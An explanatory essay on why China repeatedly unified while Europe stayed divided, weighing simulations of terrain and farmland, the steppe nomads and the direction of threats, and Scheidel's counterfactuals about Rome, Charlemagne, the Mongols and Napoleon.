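A simulation with so many assumptions could easily give the right answer by accident. The best evidence against this is that China still unified faster than Europe when Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues changed the assumptions one at a time. They tried a different measure of good farmland and a different estimate of which areas had a head start in 1000 BCE. They also tried making cells equally likely to fight any neighbour, and having states attack wherever they expected to gain the most.

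In the 2020 version, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues tried every whole number from 0 to 8 for the weight given to obstacles. Higher weights left both Europe and China more divided, but China was more united than Europe at every value. China was also more united when the researchers made secession ten times as likely, and when they made it a tenth as likely.

Another of their tests measured each cell's resources by its population around the start of the common era, when China had about twice as many people as Western Europe. To check whether China might have united simply because it had more people to fight with and over, they doubled the population of every European cell. Europe ended up much more united than before but still less united than China, so population could explain only part of the difference.

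Rivers mattered less in the simulation than either Diamond or Turchin might expect. When Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues made conquest easier between cells on the same river and harder between a river cell and one away from the river, China unified slightly more slowly. This slightly supports Turchin, who saw the rivers as a handicap, but the test doesn't cover the Grand Canal, which changed how the rivers worked together.

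These tests all vary details of one basic design, so they can't show whether a different kind of model, such as one in which a victor takes a whole kingdom at once, would produce the same result.

### Northern China as a core region

In the simulation, China usually unites from the north outward, starting on the Central Plain, which is flat and productive. The Yellow River's regular floods renewed the soil, so farmers could grow a lot even with simple tools. Wars are frequent on the plain because the land is so productive, and most end in conquest because the ground is flat. One state therefore takes control of the plain while the rougher regions to the south are still divided.

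That state then has more resources than any of its neighbours and easy routes to several other rich areas. The Central Plain is close to three smaller plains: Guanzhong in the north-west, the Jianghan Plain on the middle Yangtze, and the Yangtze delta. In 1943, the Chinese geographer Sha Xuejun called northern China and the plains next to it "the hub of China". He argued that anyone who wanted to control China had to control its heartland first, and that this required controlling the hub before that.

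The North European Plain is flat too, so flatness alone can't explain the difference. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues emphasise the shape and position of the two regions. Northern China is compact, with the Tibetan plateau on one side and the Pacific on the other. The European plain is long and open to attack from several directions, and a state fighting on several fronts must split its strength. Steppe and desert limit the simulated Chinese state's expansion to the north, so it mostly grows southward until it reaches the tropical forests of Indochina. By then its long borders make secession more likely, and it often ends up about the size and shape of historical China.

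This is the best geographic account so far of why barriers failed to keep China divided. Barriers could protect kingdoms such as Shu and Wu for decades, but the ruler of the north had the resources to keep attacking. Because the kingdoms fell further behind the north in the meantime, their barriers only delayed conquest.

### The Xian objection

If this account is right, the states that united China should have started on or near the Central Plain. Turchin checked the 2020 version against the historical record and found that most of the simulated unifications began in the wrong place, along the east coast between the mouths of the Yangtze and the Liao, a river in southern Manchuria. Only 1 of the 49 began near Xian, historically the most common starting point. He concluded that this mismatch cast serious doubt on the whole fractured-land hypothesis.

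The mismatch is worse than it looks because, in those 49 runs, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues had already given states from near the steppe an advantage in war, the factor Turchin considers most important. The unifications still started in the wrong place.

The 2023 version does better, but not in its baseline, where every unification begins on the Central Plain, the Jianghan Plain or the Yangtze delta. When Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues add the steppe and give a head start to areas with deep loess, a soft, stoneless, easily farmed soil, some unifications also begin in Guanzhong, where Xian is, and in eastern Mongolia and Manchuria. They call this broadly consistent with the historical record because all ten dynasties that ruled most or all of China came from north of the Yangtze.

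That test is fairly easy to pass. Xian and the Central Plain are both north of the Yangtze, so the test can't distinguish their account from Turchin's. The result also depends on how the Ming dynasty is classified. The 2020 version counts nine dynasties and treats the Ming as an exception from the lower Yangtze, while the 2023 version includes it among those from north of the river. Finding Guanzhong among the starting points is also a much weaker result than finding that it is the most common one.

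The simulation might do poorly on Xian because the contest function applies the same obstacle term to both sides. If Guanzhong's mountains did give its rulers a safe base for conquest, the formula cannot represent that advantage.

Turchin's objection does not refute the whole core-region argument, because the Central Plain could have helped a conqueror unify China even if the conqueror came from elsewhere. Qin came from outside the plain, but once it had taken the plain, it had the same resources as a state that had started there. Unifiers may have conquered the plain more often than they started there. If so, the simulation explains why whoever won the north could usually take the rest, but not who won the north.

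### Reunification after a collapse

In the baseline runs, China unites once and stays united, so they don't explain why the real China kept reuniting after it broke up. To study this, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues extended the simulation to 4,000 periods and added random disasters. In each period, every state had a 1 in 300 chance of collapsing, and there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that all of them collapsed at once. A collapsed state broke up into its individual cells. In the run they present, China goes through long cycles of unity and division, while Europe sometimes has a dominant state but never unites completely.

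The 2023 version reports the same pattern, which also appears in runs that begin with a Roman or Carolingian empire in Europe. This supports a geographic explanation over pure path dependence, since the regions return to their usual patterns even after losing the states that had formed there.

The simulated recovery is unrealistically slow, though. If China has to start again from single cells, reuniting it should take about as long as uniting it did the first time, which in the 2020 version was more than a thousand years. In reality, the Sui reunited China 369 years after the fall of the Han. The most likely reason is that real empires broke into a few large kingdoms, each with its own officials and army, so there was much less to rebuild. According to the 2020 paper, states could also break into larger pieces without changing the results much. But the difference matters for the history,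 because it leaves plenty of room for Greer's argument that each dynasty inherited useful institutions from the last.

### Africa and the Americas

The simulation applies the same rules everywhere, so it also makes predictions for Africa and the Americas, and the first ones were wrong. By 1500, the baseline had produced several large states in sub-Saharan Africa, where the only actual large farming state that had lasted was Ethiopia. In the Americas, it produced empires in Argentina and the eastern United States, but the most advanced actual states were in Mesoamerica and the Andes.

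Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues trace both errors mainly to the farming data, which estimate what a cell could yield rather than what people grew there. By that measure, the 50 most productive cells in the world are all in Argentina or the United States. The estimates assume that maize was available throughout the Americas from the start, but it spread slowly from Mexico, and the earliest evidence that people ate it in the middle Ohio Valley dates from about 900 CE. Farmers also lacked iron tools to break up the prairie soil. For Africa, the data overestimate yields in hot regions and leave out the diseases that weakened people and farm animals.

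They then corrected for these problems. In Africa, they lowered the productivity of hot land and prevented cells from conquering each other for the first 150 periods, to represent the region's relative isolation. In the Americas, they added the gradual spread of maize and the use of guano (bird droppings) as fertiliser around Cusco, the Inca capital. After these changes, Africa had fewer large states, and states resembling the Aztec and Inca empires appeared in roughly the right places. The results for Eurasia did not change.

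These corrections are plausible, but they don't confirm the theory. The researchers already knew where the Inca Empire was when they raised the productivity of the land around its capital. A more convincing test would correct the farming data before comparing the simulation with history. The errors also raise the question of whether similar ones affected the result for Eurasia, where the same kind of data gave the expected answer. Other measures of farmland and population gave similar results there, which is reassuring.

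The simulation's focus on cereals is also open to question. It treats cereal yields as the source of a ruler's power because early states taxed grain, which was easy to assess and store. Cook, Duprey and colleagues re-examined a 2022 article in the *Journal of Political Economy* that linked cereals to the rise of political hierarchy. They found that growing cereals did less to move societies through every level of hierarchy than the article's general claim suggested. Their finding concerns one of the ideas behind the fractured-land simulation but doesn't test the simulation itself, which seems to have no independent replications.

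### What the simulation leaves out

The states in the simulation do not plan or form alliances. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues say that even a little strategic thinking would have made the simulation too demanding to run. They expect alliances would strengthen their results, because Europe's several centres of power could have joined forces against the strongest state, whereas China's smaller states would have given in to the north.

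That conjecture may be right, but alliances could also have kept China divided. Suppose the strongest state has 40 units and three rivals have 20 each. On flat ground, each rival alone would win a third of its wars against the strongest state, but the three together would have 60 units and win three-fifths. The simulation doesn't include the decisions that determine whether they combine in time, so we can't use it to judge whether China's weaker states were doomed or merely failed to cooperate.

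Military technology does not change either, so the obstacle values are the same in 1000 BCE as in 1500, although ships, fortifications and siege methods had all changed by then. The paper defends this by arguing that there is little evidence that new weapons favoured one kind of terrain over another. It also leaves out Hoffman's idea that frequent wars made European weapons better, arguing that it is not needed to explain why Europe was divided. The simulation stops before gunpowder armies and ocean-going fleets had their full effect, yet the paper applies it to the failures of Louis XIV and Napoleon, who fought long after 1500.

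The simulation's most revealing omission is any source of military strength other than farmland. People on poor land therefore can't conquer people on rich land except by extraordinary luck. In the thirteenth century the Mongols, whose grassland was poor for growing grain but ideal for raising horses, conquered richer lands and built an empire across most of Eurasia. Nothing like that empire appears in the run the paper describes.

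## The steppe and the direction of threats

Grassland gave the Mongols military strength that grain yields do not measure. The Eurasian steppe runs some 7,000 kilometres from Manchuria to Wallachia, in modern Romania, and herders there began riding horses around 1000 BCE. Turchin explains that relatively few herders could threaten much larger farming populations because they had plenty of horses, every adult man fought, and they grew up riding and shooting.

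The nomads were also hard to defeat permanently. A Chinese army on the steppe found no towns to capture, as Ko and colleagues point out, and the herders could take their wealth with them when they retreated. Riders could cross the grassland from Mongolia to the Black Sea in weeks, while an army on foot depended on porters. The eleventh-century scholar Shen Kuo calculated that a soldier could march for 18 days if one porter carried his supplies, but that a 31-day campaign would take three porters per soldier. China's rulers could not end the threat until Russia expanded into Central Asia in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and cut off the nomads' retreat. The Qing conquered the last major nomadic empire, the Zunghar khanate, in 1755.

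Several scholars believe that this long conflict helped create China's empires. They use the term "steppe effect" for the tendency of large empires to form near the Eurasian grasslands, under pressure from mounted nomads.

### Shadow empires and mirror empires

A government can't easily live off herders, because livestock is harder to store than grain and people with horses and bows can fight a tax collector or ride away. *A Theory for Formation of Large Empires* (Turchin 2009) explains that the anthropologist Thomas Barfield and the historian Nikolai Kradin concluded that a large nomadic state had to live off farmers, by robbing them, extorting tribute from their rulers or controlling their trade routes. One tribe could raid a small farming state, but extorting a large one took many tribes acting together. Barfield called the resulting confederations shadow empires and argued that their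 size depended on the size of the neighboring farming empire.

Barfield's account starts with the farming empire, so it explains the size of the nomadic confederations but not why China had an empire. Turchin added that confederations able to raid deep into farmland also pushed farming states to become larger and stronger. Larger farming states then gave the nomads more reason to combine, so each side's growth encouraged the other's. Turchin calls the resulting pairs mirror empires. His examples pair the Xiongnu confederation with the Qin and Han dynasties, the Turks with the Sui and Tang, and the Mongols with the Song.

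These pairs do not show which side grew first. The earliest one fits Barfield better, because the Xiongnu united under a single ruler in 209 BCE, twelve years after Qin conquered its last rival. But smaller nomadic groups were already dangerous before Qin unified China, and the three Chinese states that bordered the steppe, Qin, Zhao and Yan, had all built long walls. The Mongol case also fits the theory poorly, since the Mongols conquered the Song and united China themselves rather than frightening the Song into uniting it. Nomad conquest is a simpler way for the steppe to produce a large Chinese empire, and by Turchin's count northern invaders took the whole country twice.

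### One dangerous frontier or several

Nomads attacked both China and Europe, so their presence alone can't explain why only China united. Ko and colleagues argue that the direction of the attacks explains it. Before 1800, every major invasion of China came from the north, because sea, mountains and rainforest protected its other sides. Europe faced Vikings from the north, Arabs and Berbers from the south, Magyars and Mongols from the east, and later the Ottomans from the south-east.

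China was also more exposed to the steppe. Guangzhou, on China's south coast, is almost as close to the steppe as Vienna. Of the seven major waves of nomadic invasion in Eurasia since the first century CE, six reached China and two reached Europe.

To show why direction might matter, Ko and colleagues represent a region as a line of length 1, with people and taxable income spread evenly along it. An outside threat does the most damage at the frontier and less further inland. Each ruler chooses one capital and pays for an army of strength M. The cost is proportional to M², so doubling the army quadruples the bill. At a distance t from the capital, the army's strength is

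M − βt²

where β measures how hard it is to project force. This is like Boulding's loss-of-strength gradient, except that each further kilometre costs more than the last. If the armies leave too many people unprotected, a revolution overthrows every ruler. The model compares one empire with two equal states and asks whether the rulers in each case can pay for their armies out of taxes.

Suppose, using simplified, invented numbers, that the whole line pays 100 in taxes, so two equal states would have 50 each, and that an army of strength M costs M². To stop an invasion, an army must reach the frontier with as much strength as the invader. Rulers with one dangerous frontier put their capital on it, so their army loses no strength on the way. An empire with two puts its capital in the middle, so its army must travel half the length of the line to reach either one. If β is 24, it loses 24 × 0.5²,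 or 6.

| Threat | Two states with 50 each | One empire with 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength 8, one side | Frontier state needs 8² = 64 and cannot pay | Needs 64 and can pay |
| Strength 5, one side | Frontier state needs 5² = 25 and can pay | Needs 25 and can pay |
| Strength 5, both sides | Each state needs 25 and can pay | Needs (5 + 6)² = 121 and cannot pay |

A severe threat from one side ruins the state on that frontier, which must pay for the whole defense with half the taxes while the state behind it pays nothing. Weaker threats ruin an empire if they come from both sides, because its army has to be strong enough to reach two distant frontiers. A weak threat from one side ruins neither the frontier state nor the empire, so the direction of a threat matters only if the threat is serious.

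The result for two frontiers also depends on slow transport. If β were 4, the empire's army would lose only 1 on the way and cost 36, less than the 50 the two states spend together. Ko and colleagues state this condition and think premodern logistics were slow enough to meet it.

A less realistic assumption is that neighbours never share the cost of defence through alliances or subsidies. In the first row of the table, the two states have 100 between them and need only 64, so an alliance could save both if each contributed 32. The model also takes the number of states as given. It therefore gives a good reason to pool defence against a severe threat from one side, but an empire is only one way to do that.

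One testable prediction of Ko and colleagues' model is that an empire with a single dangerous frontier should put its capital near it, even if most of its people live elsewhere. By a fairly loose count, China was united for 1,418 years between 221 BCE and 1911. Changan, at modern Xian, was the capital for 553 of those years and Beijing for 634. Under the Han, only about 4 percent of the population lived in the region around Changan. When the main threat shifted east towards Manchuria in the second millennium, Beijing replaced Changan as the usual capital. This is good evidence that emperors organised their states around the northern frontier, but they could have done so whatever had created the empire.

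Another prediction is that taxes should be higher in a divided region, where rulers also arm against each other. In 1750, European governments collected an average of 58 grams of silver per person, while China's collected 11.8. These figures fit the prediction, but China's rulers may also have taxed lightly because they found it hard to supervise distant officials.

### Attacks and unity, decade by decade

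Farmland and mountains change little from one decade to the next, but the number of nomadic attacks varies widely. Ko and colleagues used this variation to test their theory on 203 decades of Chinese history, ending in 1839. For each decade, they recorded whether a single regime ruled China and how many times nomads attacked the Central Plain. The average was about 2.5 attacks per decade.

Each additional attack went with a 1.2-point fall in the probability of unity in the same decade and a 1.96-point rise in the next. This is the pattern they expected, since an invasion may first break up a weak state and then encourage its successors to unite. Because unity in one decade also makes unity in later decades more likely, the effect builds up over time. Their estimates imply that it ends up about 8.3 times as large:

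(1.96 − 1.20) × 8.3 ≈ 6.3 percentage points

A second method, which also allowed unity to affect the number of attacks, gave 8.3 points. In those estimates, unity was followed by about two fewer attacks in the next decade. Part of the link between attacks and division therefore seems to be due to a divided China being an easier target.

These results are the most direct evidence for the steppe effect, but they are less solid than the headline figures suggest. The long-run estimate of 6.3 points comes from the small difference between two opposite effects, each with a standard error of about 0.6 points. Ko and colleagues' test rules out that both effects are zero, but it doesn't show that the later gain in unity outweighs the initial loss.

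They also tried to isolate the attacks that bad weather had caused, since losing their herds to drought and cold drove nomads to raid. This raised the estimate to 20.4 points, but they warn that weather could have affected unity in other ways. Their records of droughts and floods come from the Central Plain, where a drought would also have ruined Chinese harvests and weakened the government. Weather records from the steppe would make a better test.

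Chen and Ma, using their own annual record of states and wars, similarly found that wars between nomads and farming states led to fewer and larger farming states. They define China much more broadly than Ko and colleagues do, so the result does not seem to depend on where one draws the border.

No one has run the same test on Europe, because counts of European states exist only for each century. The theory fits some periods of European history. Charlemagne's successors struggled against Vikings, Magyars and Muslims at the same time, and their empire broke up. When the Ottomans later became a sustained threat from one direction, states in central and eastern Europe fought each other less and became larger.

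But the number of European states kept rising after 1100, when the outside threats had largely receded. Ko and colleagues admit that their theory can't explain this, or why China's periods of division became much shorter in the second millennium. For Europe, they suggest that early division had already let the Church and independent cities grow strong enough to keep the continent divided. For China, they credit better institutions, especially the civil service examinations.

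### Where very large empires formed

If the steppe effect is general, very large empires should be common near the grasslands everywhere. Turchin counted more than sixty empires between 3000 BCE and 1800 CE that ruled at least a million square kilometres at their peak. He found that over 90 percent began inside or next to the arid belt from the Sahara to the Gobi. In his later review of Scheidel, he adds that such empires quickly become rarer with distance from the steppe.

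Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera’s Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) objects that the count treats the long history of Rome and Byzantium as one empire but every Chinese or Mongol dynasty as a new one. Counting dynasties separately makes sense for measuring how often China reunited, but they are not independent cases, since later dynasties could copy earlier ones. The arid belt is also much larger than the steppe, and it runs past the Nile and Mesopotamia, where people farmed and built states very early. The figure of 90 percent would mean more if we knew how much of the world's early farmland also lay near the belt.

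Turchin lists fifteen unifications of China, some of them partial, and fourteen began in the north. Eight of these started in the north-west, three in the north-east and three in the north-central region along the Yellow River. If rich farmland alone decided who united China, the Yellow River region should have produced far more unifications.

The regions most sheltered from the steppe, which the historian Victor Lieberman calls the protected zone, were western Europe, southern India and Southeast Asia. None of them repeatedly produced very large empires. This supports the steppe effect, but southern India and Southeast Asia had other obstacles to empire. In the fractured-land simulation, terrain and heat hold back empires in both regions even when distance to the steppe has no effect. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues add that Southeast Asia had fewer people than Eurasia's other major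 regions until the nineteenth century.

The North European Plain offers a better comparison, because its two ends have similar terrain. Its eastern end borders the steppe, and eastern Europe produced several very large empires, most recently Russia. Its western end is far from the steppe and produced none that lasted. This comparison is still not conclusive, because in the fractured-land runs without obstacles, the east conquered the west even though nomads had no special role.

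### Simulations with and without nomads

Two groups of modellers have tried to measure the steppe's influence across Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) simulated states that could gain or lose traits that help large groups cooperate. These traits were burdensome to maintain, so they spread only where war was intense, and war became more intense as cavalry and other military technology spread outward from the steppe.

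Their model explained 65 percent of the variation in where large states stood over the three thousand years, but only 16 percent without the spread of military technology. Discover reported that only four of its twelve parameters had large effects. The drop from 65 to 16 percent shows that large states clustered where the technology arrived early. It doesn't prove that pressure from nomads was the reason, because any other factor with the same geographical pattern would also have improved the fit.

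Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, identifies other weaknesses in the 2013 model. The model assumes that the whole steppe exerted pressure from 1500 BCE, five centuries before horse cavalry. It also produces thousands of tiny, short-lived states that do not appear in the record, and it misses the sharp increase in the size of empires after 600 BCE.

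Bennett's model includes the nomads themselves. He divided the map into areas of about 25,000 square kilometres. A farming state can annex an area if it can send at least 20 percent more warriors there than the defender can. Its reach depends on how many warriors each supply officer can support per 100 kilometres. When a state has more warriors than its land can feed, it splits in a civil war.

Around 1000 BCE, tribes north of the Black and Caspian Seas invent horse cavalry, which takes about 500 years to spread across the steppe. Each tribe can extort farming states within 200 kilometres. Once the states within a tribe's reach have more than about 6 million people, the tribes form a confederation that can strike 550 kilometres into farmland. Threatened states improve their armies, and their neighbours then have to catch up, so the effects spread far beyond the nomads' reach.

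Across 32 runs, the model explained 73 percent of the variation in where large states and nomadic confederations were located. When Bennett removed the nomads, no very large states formed. He also tried a version in which armies improved steadily as the world's population grew. States still became fairly large, but their armies all improved together, so none could dominate. In his model, very large empires require a military shock that reaches some states before others.

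The high score is partly due to Bennett fitting the model to the history. He chose the threshold of 6 million people because it gave the right date for the first confederation, that of the Scythians. A more serious problem for comparing Europe and China is that after 500 CE the model fills Europe with a few very large states, like East Asia, when in reality Europe was breaking up. Bennett concludes that the model needs something else to account for Europe's many states. The direction of threats is a natural candidate, since the model's farming states don't have to divide their armies between distant frontiers.

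Bennett's model also offers an answer to the most obvious objection, that Rome grew far from the steppe. Its Mediterranean states never face the nomads directly. They get stronger armies by descending from the states of south-west Asia or competing with them, and they can move troops by sea as if the distance were 30 percent of its actual length. Rome could therefore be an indirect product of the steppe, though the model does not show that Roman armies actually improved for this reason. Rome does not refute Turchin, who describes mirror empires as only one route to a very large state, but it does show that an empire can grow very large without nomads on its border.

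The steppe matters much less in the fractured-land simulation. In one set of runs, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues made the steppe easy for riders to travel and a source of military pressure. In another, they adjusted its productivity to reflect herding instead of grain. China unified slightly faster in both, but the contrast with Europe stayed much the same.

The two simulations probably disagree because they limit the size of states differently. In Bennett's, supply lines stop a state from growing until its army improves, which happens mainly because of the nomads. In the basic version of the fractured-land simulation, armies lose no strength with distance on land, so a successful state can keep growing until its borders start to break away. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues got similar results when they added transport costs. The steppe may therefore have been necessary for very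 large empires in general but not for China to unite before Europe.

### Telling the steppe from the farmland

Northern China had both the country's most productive early farmland and its most dangerous frontier, so either explanation could account for why unifiers came from the north. To test them against each other, we need times or places where their predictions differ.

One such time is the period before horse archers existed. Lü Buwei, chancellor of Qin in the third century BCE, believed that China had tens of thousands of states around 2200 BCE, about 3,000 around 1600 BCE and only a handful in his day. The early numbers are closer to legend than to a census. But if the trend was real, states in China were already merging centuries before mounted nomads could have pushed them to, which supports farmland and ordinary conquest as explanations.

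The end of the nomadic threat in 1755 provides another test of whether the steppe kept China united. Qing military spending fell steadily over the next century, as Ko and colleagues' model would predict, but the empire lasted until the early twentieth century. Either the steppe threat was no longer what held the empire together, or by then its institutions could hold it together alone.

The origins of China's unifiers support the steppe account more clearly. More of them came from the north-west than from the Central Plain, despite the north-west's poorer farmland, and the north-west had more contact with nomads. The two accounts could plausibly both be right. Frontier warfare may have made the north-western states good enough at fighting to take the Central Plain, whose farmland then gave them the resources to unify the rest of China.

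In *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* (2020), Currie, Turchin and colleagues statistically compared the influence of farming and the steppe across Africa, Europe and Asia. Large societies were more common where people had farmed for longer and where the steppe was closer. This suggests that the steppe's influence was not simply a by-product of early farming, although how long people have farmed a region does not measure how much its land can produce.

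Computer models can also separate the effect of the nomads from the effect of where farming states began, by moving one and leaving the other in place. Bennett's *Exploring Alternative Ancient Histories* describes an experiment in which the first farming states appeared in the Mekong and Ganges valleys instead of along the Nile, in Mesopotamia and on the Yellow River. The nomads stayed where they were, but China's first empire came from the south. It expanded northward into land that no state had yet taken and met the nomads about a thousand years later than in reality. Where China's unifiers came from therefore also depended on where farming states had started, even in a model where very large empires don't form without nomads.

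## Why Rome rose once and was never rebuilt

None of the geographic explanations easily accounts for Rome, which built a lasting empire on Europe's broken terrain and far from the steppe. Scheidel argues that Rome had a combination of advantages that no later European power had. He thinks later attempts at empire failed because several things would have had to happen differently at once for them to succeed.

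Scheidel has little interest in why Rome fell. In a summary of his book, he points out that every empire broke up at some point unless it turned into a nation state. Bennett similarly found that all of the largest simulated empires ended in civil war, and that larger empires did not last longer, either in the model or in the historical record.

### An army of citizens and allies

Rome's greatest advantage was the number of men it could put in the field. Koyama estimated the share of the population that various states kept under arms:

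| State | Year | Population | Army | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Republic | 225 BCE | 3 million | 160,000 | 5.3% |
| Roman Empire | 100 CE | 60 million | 360,000 | 0.6% |
| England | 1600 | 4 million | 18,000 | 0.45% |
| France | 1695 | 20 million | 400,000 | 2% |
| England | 1695 | 5 million | 100,000 | 2% |
| Sweden | 1707 | 1.4 million | 120,000 | 8.5% |
| Prussia | 1750 | 3.75 million | 150,000 | 4% |

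Most farming societies kept less than 1 percent of their people under arms, because soldiers ate food without growing any. The Republic kept 5.3 percent under arms, or roughly one adult man in five. At the empire's rate under Trajan in 100 CE, it would have had only 18,000 soldiers. The empire had twenty times as many people as the Republic but little more than twice as many troops, which suggests that Rome needed mass mobilisation to conquer its territory but not to hold it.

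The Republic could field so many soldiers because it conscripted its citizens instead of taxing them heavily. It was also unusually willing to give citizenship to immigrants and freed slaves. Defeated Italian cities became allies that supplied troops for the next war and shared the profits. Koyama compares this to a criminal gang that compensates its victims by enrolling them in further crimes. The arrangement depended on continually defeating new enemies, and Rome was at war in 291 of the 310 years from 410 to 101 BCE.

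The alliance also held up well under pressure. The Carthaginian general Hannibal invaded Italy in 218 BCE and won several major battles, but he struggled to persuade Italian elites to abandon Rome.

Sweden shows that a high rate of mobilisation is not enough. It armed a larger share of its people than Rome did, but it had fewer than half as many people, and its military power collapsed during the eighteenth century. France in 1695 had an army two and a half times the size of the Republic's, but its neighbours were also mobilising heavily. Rome was so dangerous because its rivals could not mobilise as heavily as it did.

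### Weak neighbours and control of the sea

The Seleucid and Ptolemaic kingdoms, which two of Alexander the Great's generals founded in Asia and Egypt, were among Rome's strongest rivals. Each relied on about 36,000 heavy infantry and cavalry and some 15,000 mercenaries, less than a third of Rome's total. These men were well trained and hard to replace, so a Hellenistic king could not withstand many defeats. Rome lost many battles but raised new armies. The tribal societies of northern and western Europe were even less able to match Rome.

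Rome's location also helped. The first large states had formed in the Middle East, and their wars and alliances were slow to reach the western Mediterranean. Rome could therefore take over Italy without a great power interfering. When Rome later confronted the eastern kingdoms, they were fighting each other, Scheidel told Stanford News (*The absence of the Roman Empire fueled Western civilization, Stanford scholar says*). No later conqueror could have had the same opportunity, because Rome's expansion had ended the isolation of the west.

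Rome won control of the western Mediterranean early, in its first war with Carthage (264–241 BCE). It later held the sea's entire coastline, which Scheidel says no other power ever did for long. He doubts Rome could have managed this against several naval powers, given how much trouble it had with Carthage alone.

The weather may also have helped Rome. Koyama cites the historian Kyle Harper, who found that harvests grew during Rome's expansion because the Mediterranean climate was unusually warm and wet, and more predictable. Southern Europe was also much more densely populated than the north-west, but this lead shrank after farmers cleared the northern forests and adopted the iron plough. A medieval ruler of Italy would have faced a far more populous north than Caesar did.

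### The minimal rewrite

Scheidel uses counterfactuals, which are arguments about what would have happened if some event had gone differently, to judge how secure Rome's success was. Changing enough events can produce any outcome, so he follows two rules. The first, the minimal rewrite, is to change actual history as little as possible and never arbitrarily. The second is that an important argument can't depend on the knock-on effects of the change. For example, a historian may ask whether Rome would have survived if Hannibal had marched on the city after winning at Cannae in 216 BCE, but may not then assume that Rome's fall would have inspired the Gauls to unite and build an empire.

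An outcome is fragile if a small change would have produced a different one. By this test, Rome was vulnerable mainly in the late fourth century BCE, when Alexander could have taken his army west and upset the balance of power in Italy. Scheidel calls another possible change, Hannibal's march on Rome, "unpromising". Most modern scholars think Hannibal had too few men to besiege the city. Between 216 and 214 BCE he failed three times to take Nola, a much smaller city.

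Scheidel concludes that Rome was lucky in its starting conditions, but that its failure became increasingly unlikely from the third century BCE on. He then applies the same method to later empires, asking how much history would have to change for one to succeed.

### From Justinian to the German emperors

Justinian I, who ruled the eastern Roman Empire from 527 to 565, may have had the best chance of rebuilding the empire. His armies took back North Africa and Italy, but bubonic plague and foreign invasions soon reversed many of these gains. Even without the plague, which would already be a large change to history, he would have needed quieter frontiers and many more soldiers. Scheidel argues that the eastern empire never had the manpower that had once let Rome conquer and hold large parts of western Europe.

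Arab and Berber armies conquered most of Iberia after 711. The obvious small change to history would be for the Frankish leader Charles Martel to lose to a Muslim army in 732, near Poitiers in modern France. A Muslim victory could have led to further conquests, but to create a European empire the caliphs would also have had to keep control of lands thousands of kilometres from their capital. They lost control even of Iberia, which broke away in 756 after a revolution in the Middle East overthrew the ruling dynasty.

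The Frankish king Charlemagne, who became emperor in 800, ruled much of western Europe. But his nobles lived off their own lands, which made them hard to control, and the Roman tax system had decayed. In *Excerpts from Escape from Rome*, Scheidel suggests a new Rome might have been possible if taxation and central government had survived. Better luck with heirs would probably not have been enough. Charlemagne's empire passed intact to Louis the Pious, his only surviving legitimate son, but Louis's sons divided it in 843.

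The emperors who ruled Germany and parts of Italy from the tenth to the thirteenth centuries faced even more obstacles. According to Koyama, conquering the territory would not have been enough to rebuild a centralised empire. An emperor would also have had to create a tax system from scratch, destroy the local nobilities, crush the independent cities and bring the Church under control.

### The Mongols

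Mongol armies defeated the Poles and Hungarians in 1241 but withdrew the following year. A popular explanation is that the Great Khan Ögedei had died, so the smallest change to history that might have kept the Mongols in Europe is for him to have lived longer. Scheidel doubts that they could have conquered western Europe even if they had continued their campaign.

One problem for the Mongol invaders was finding enough grass for their horses. According to a review from the Cato Institute, they had about 100,000 mounted warriors and hundreds of thousands of horses. Koyama says Mongol armies depended on about ten horses per man, which would bring the total to a million. He thinks central and western Europe could not have fed that many.

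Europe's many stone castles and fortified towns were another problem, since the Mongols would have had to take them one at a time. Scheidel, quoted in The New York Review of Books, also notes that "there was no central government to offer surrender."

Walls and a lack of pasture did not always stop the Mongols, who conquered southern China after more than forty years of war against the Song. Europe's lack of a central government is therefore the more interesting part of Scheidel's argument. Song loyalists fought on for three years after the court surrendered its capital in 1276, but the Mongols had already captured the government of a very large state. Europe had no comparable government to capture. Koyama adds that even a complete Mongol victory over Europe's field armies would probably have left the unconquered areas more divided than before.

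### Charles V, Louis XIV and Napoleon

The Habsburg emperor Charles V came closer than anyone since Rome to ruling Europe, according to Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues. He inherited his lands in Spain, Italy, Germany and the Low Countries through generations of successful marriages and luck, and he governed them as separate kingdoms. He had to fight the Ottomans in the Mediterranean, France in Italy and Protestant princes in Germany, and could not concentrate on any one of them. When he gave up power in the 1550s, he divided his lands between his son and his brother.

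Without the Reformation, Charles V would still have faced France and the Ottomans. To found a lasting empire, he would probably have needed at least two of these three conflicts to disappear, and he or his heirs would then have had to merge kingdoms with different laws and taxes.

Louis XIV had a more unified state and, in 1695, four times as many soldiers as England. But he was fighting a coalition, so he would have needed his enemies to stay apart in one war after another. Scheidel thinks that by then the system of rival states was too well established for any one power to overturn.

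Napoleon shared one of Rome's advantages, large-scale mass mobilisation. Scheidel dates its return to the French Revolution, although Sweden and Prussia had reached similar rates earlier with much smaller populations. But Napoleon did not have Rome's weak neighbours, and after the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805, Britain commanded the sea. The usual small counterfactual is that he never invaded Russia in 1812. That would have saved a huge army, but Britain would still have had its navy and the money to pay for new coalitions.

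Turchin thinks the contrast with China is less stark than these failures suggest. He counts Napoleonic France and the Third Reich among the states that briefly united parts of Europe comparable in size to Chinese empires. Scheidel's claim that no power after Rome ruled more than about 20 percent of Europeans presumably excludes these short-lived conquests. It is therefore much safer to say that nobody built a lasting empire than that nobody came close.

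### How the causes fit together

Scheidel separates the immediate causes of Europe's division, such as weak taxation and powerful nobles, from the geographic conditions that shaped them. His geographic argument differs from Diamond's in that he thinks mountains mattered both because they separated European states from one another and because they kept out invaders from the steppe.

He traces this to the collision of the African and Eurasian tectonic plates, which raised the Alps and the Carpathians. Without the Carpathians, he argues, the steppe would reach Vienna, and without the Alps it might extend further west. Mounted warriors might then have pushed Europe towards repeated empires, as he believes they did in China.

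This counterfactual breaks his own rule that rewrites should be minimal, since removing two mountain ranges is a very large change. It would also have changed Europe's climate, rivers and farming, so nobody can say with any confidence what kind of states would have formed. The counterfactual is better read as an explanation of how he thinks terrain and the steppe are connected.

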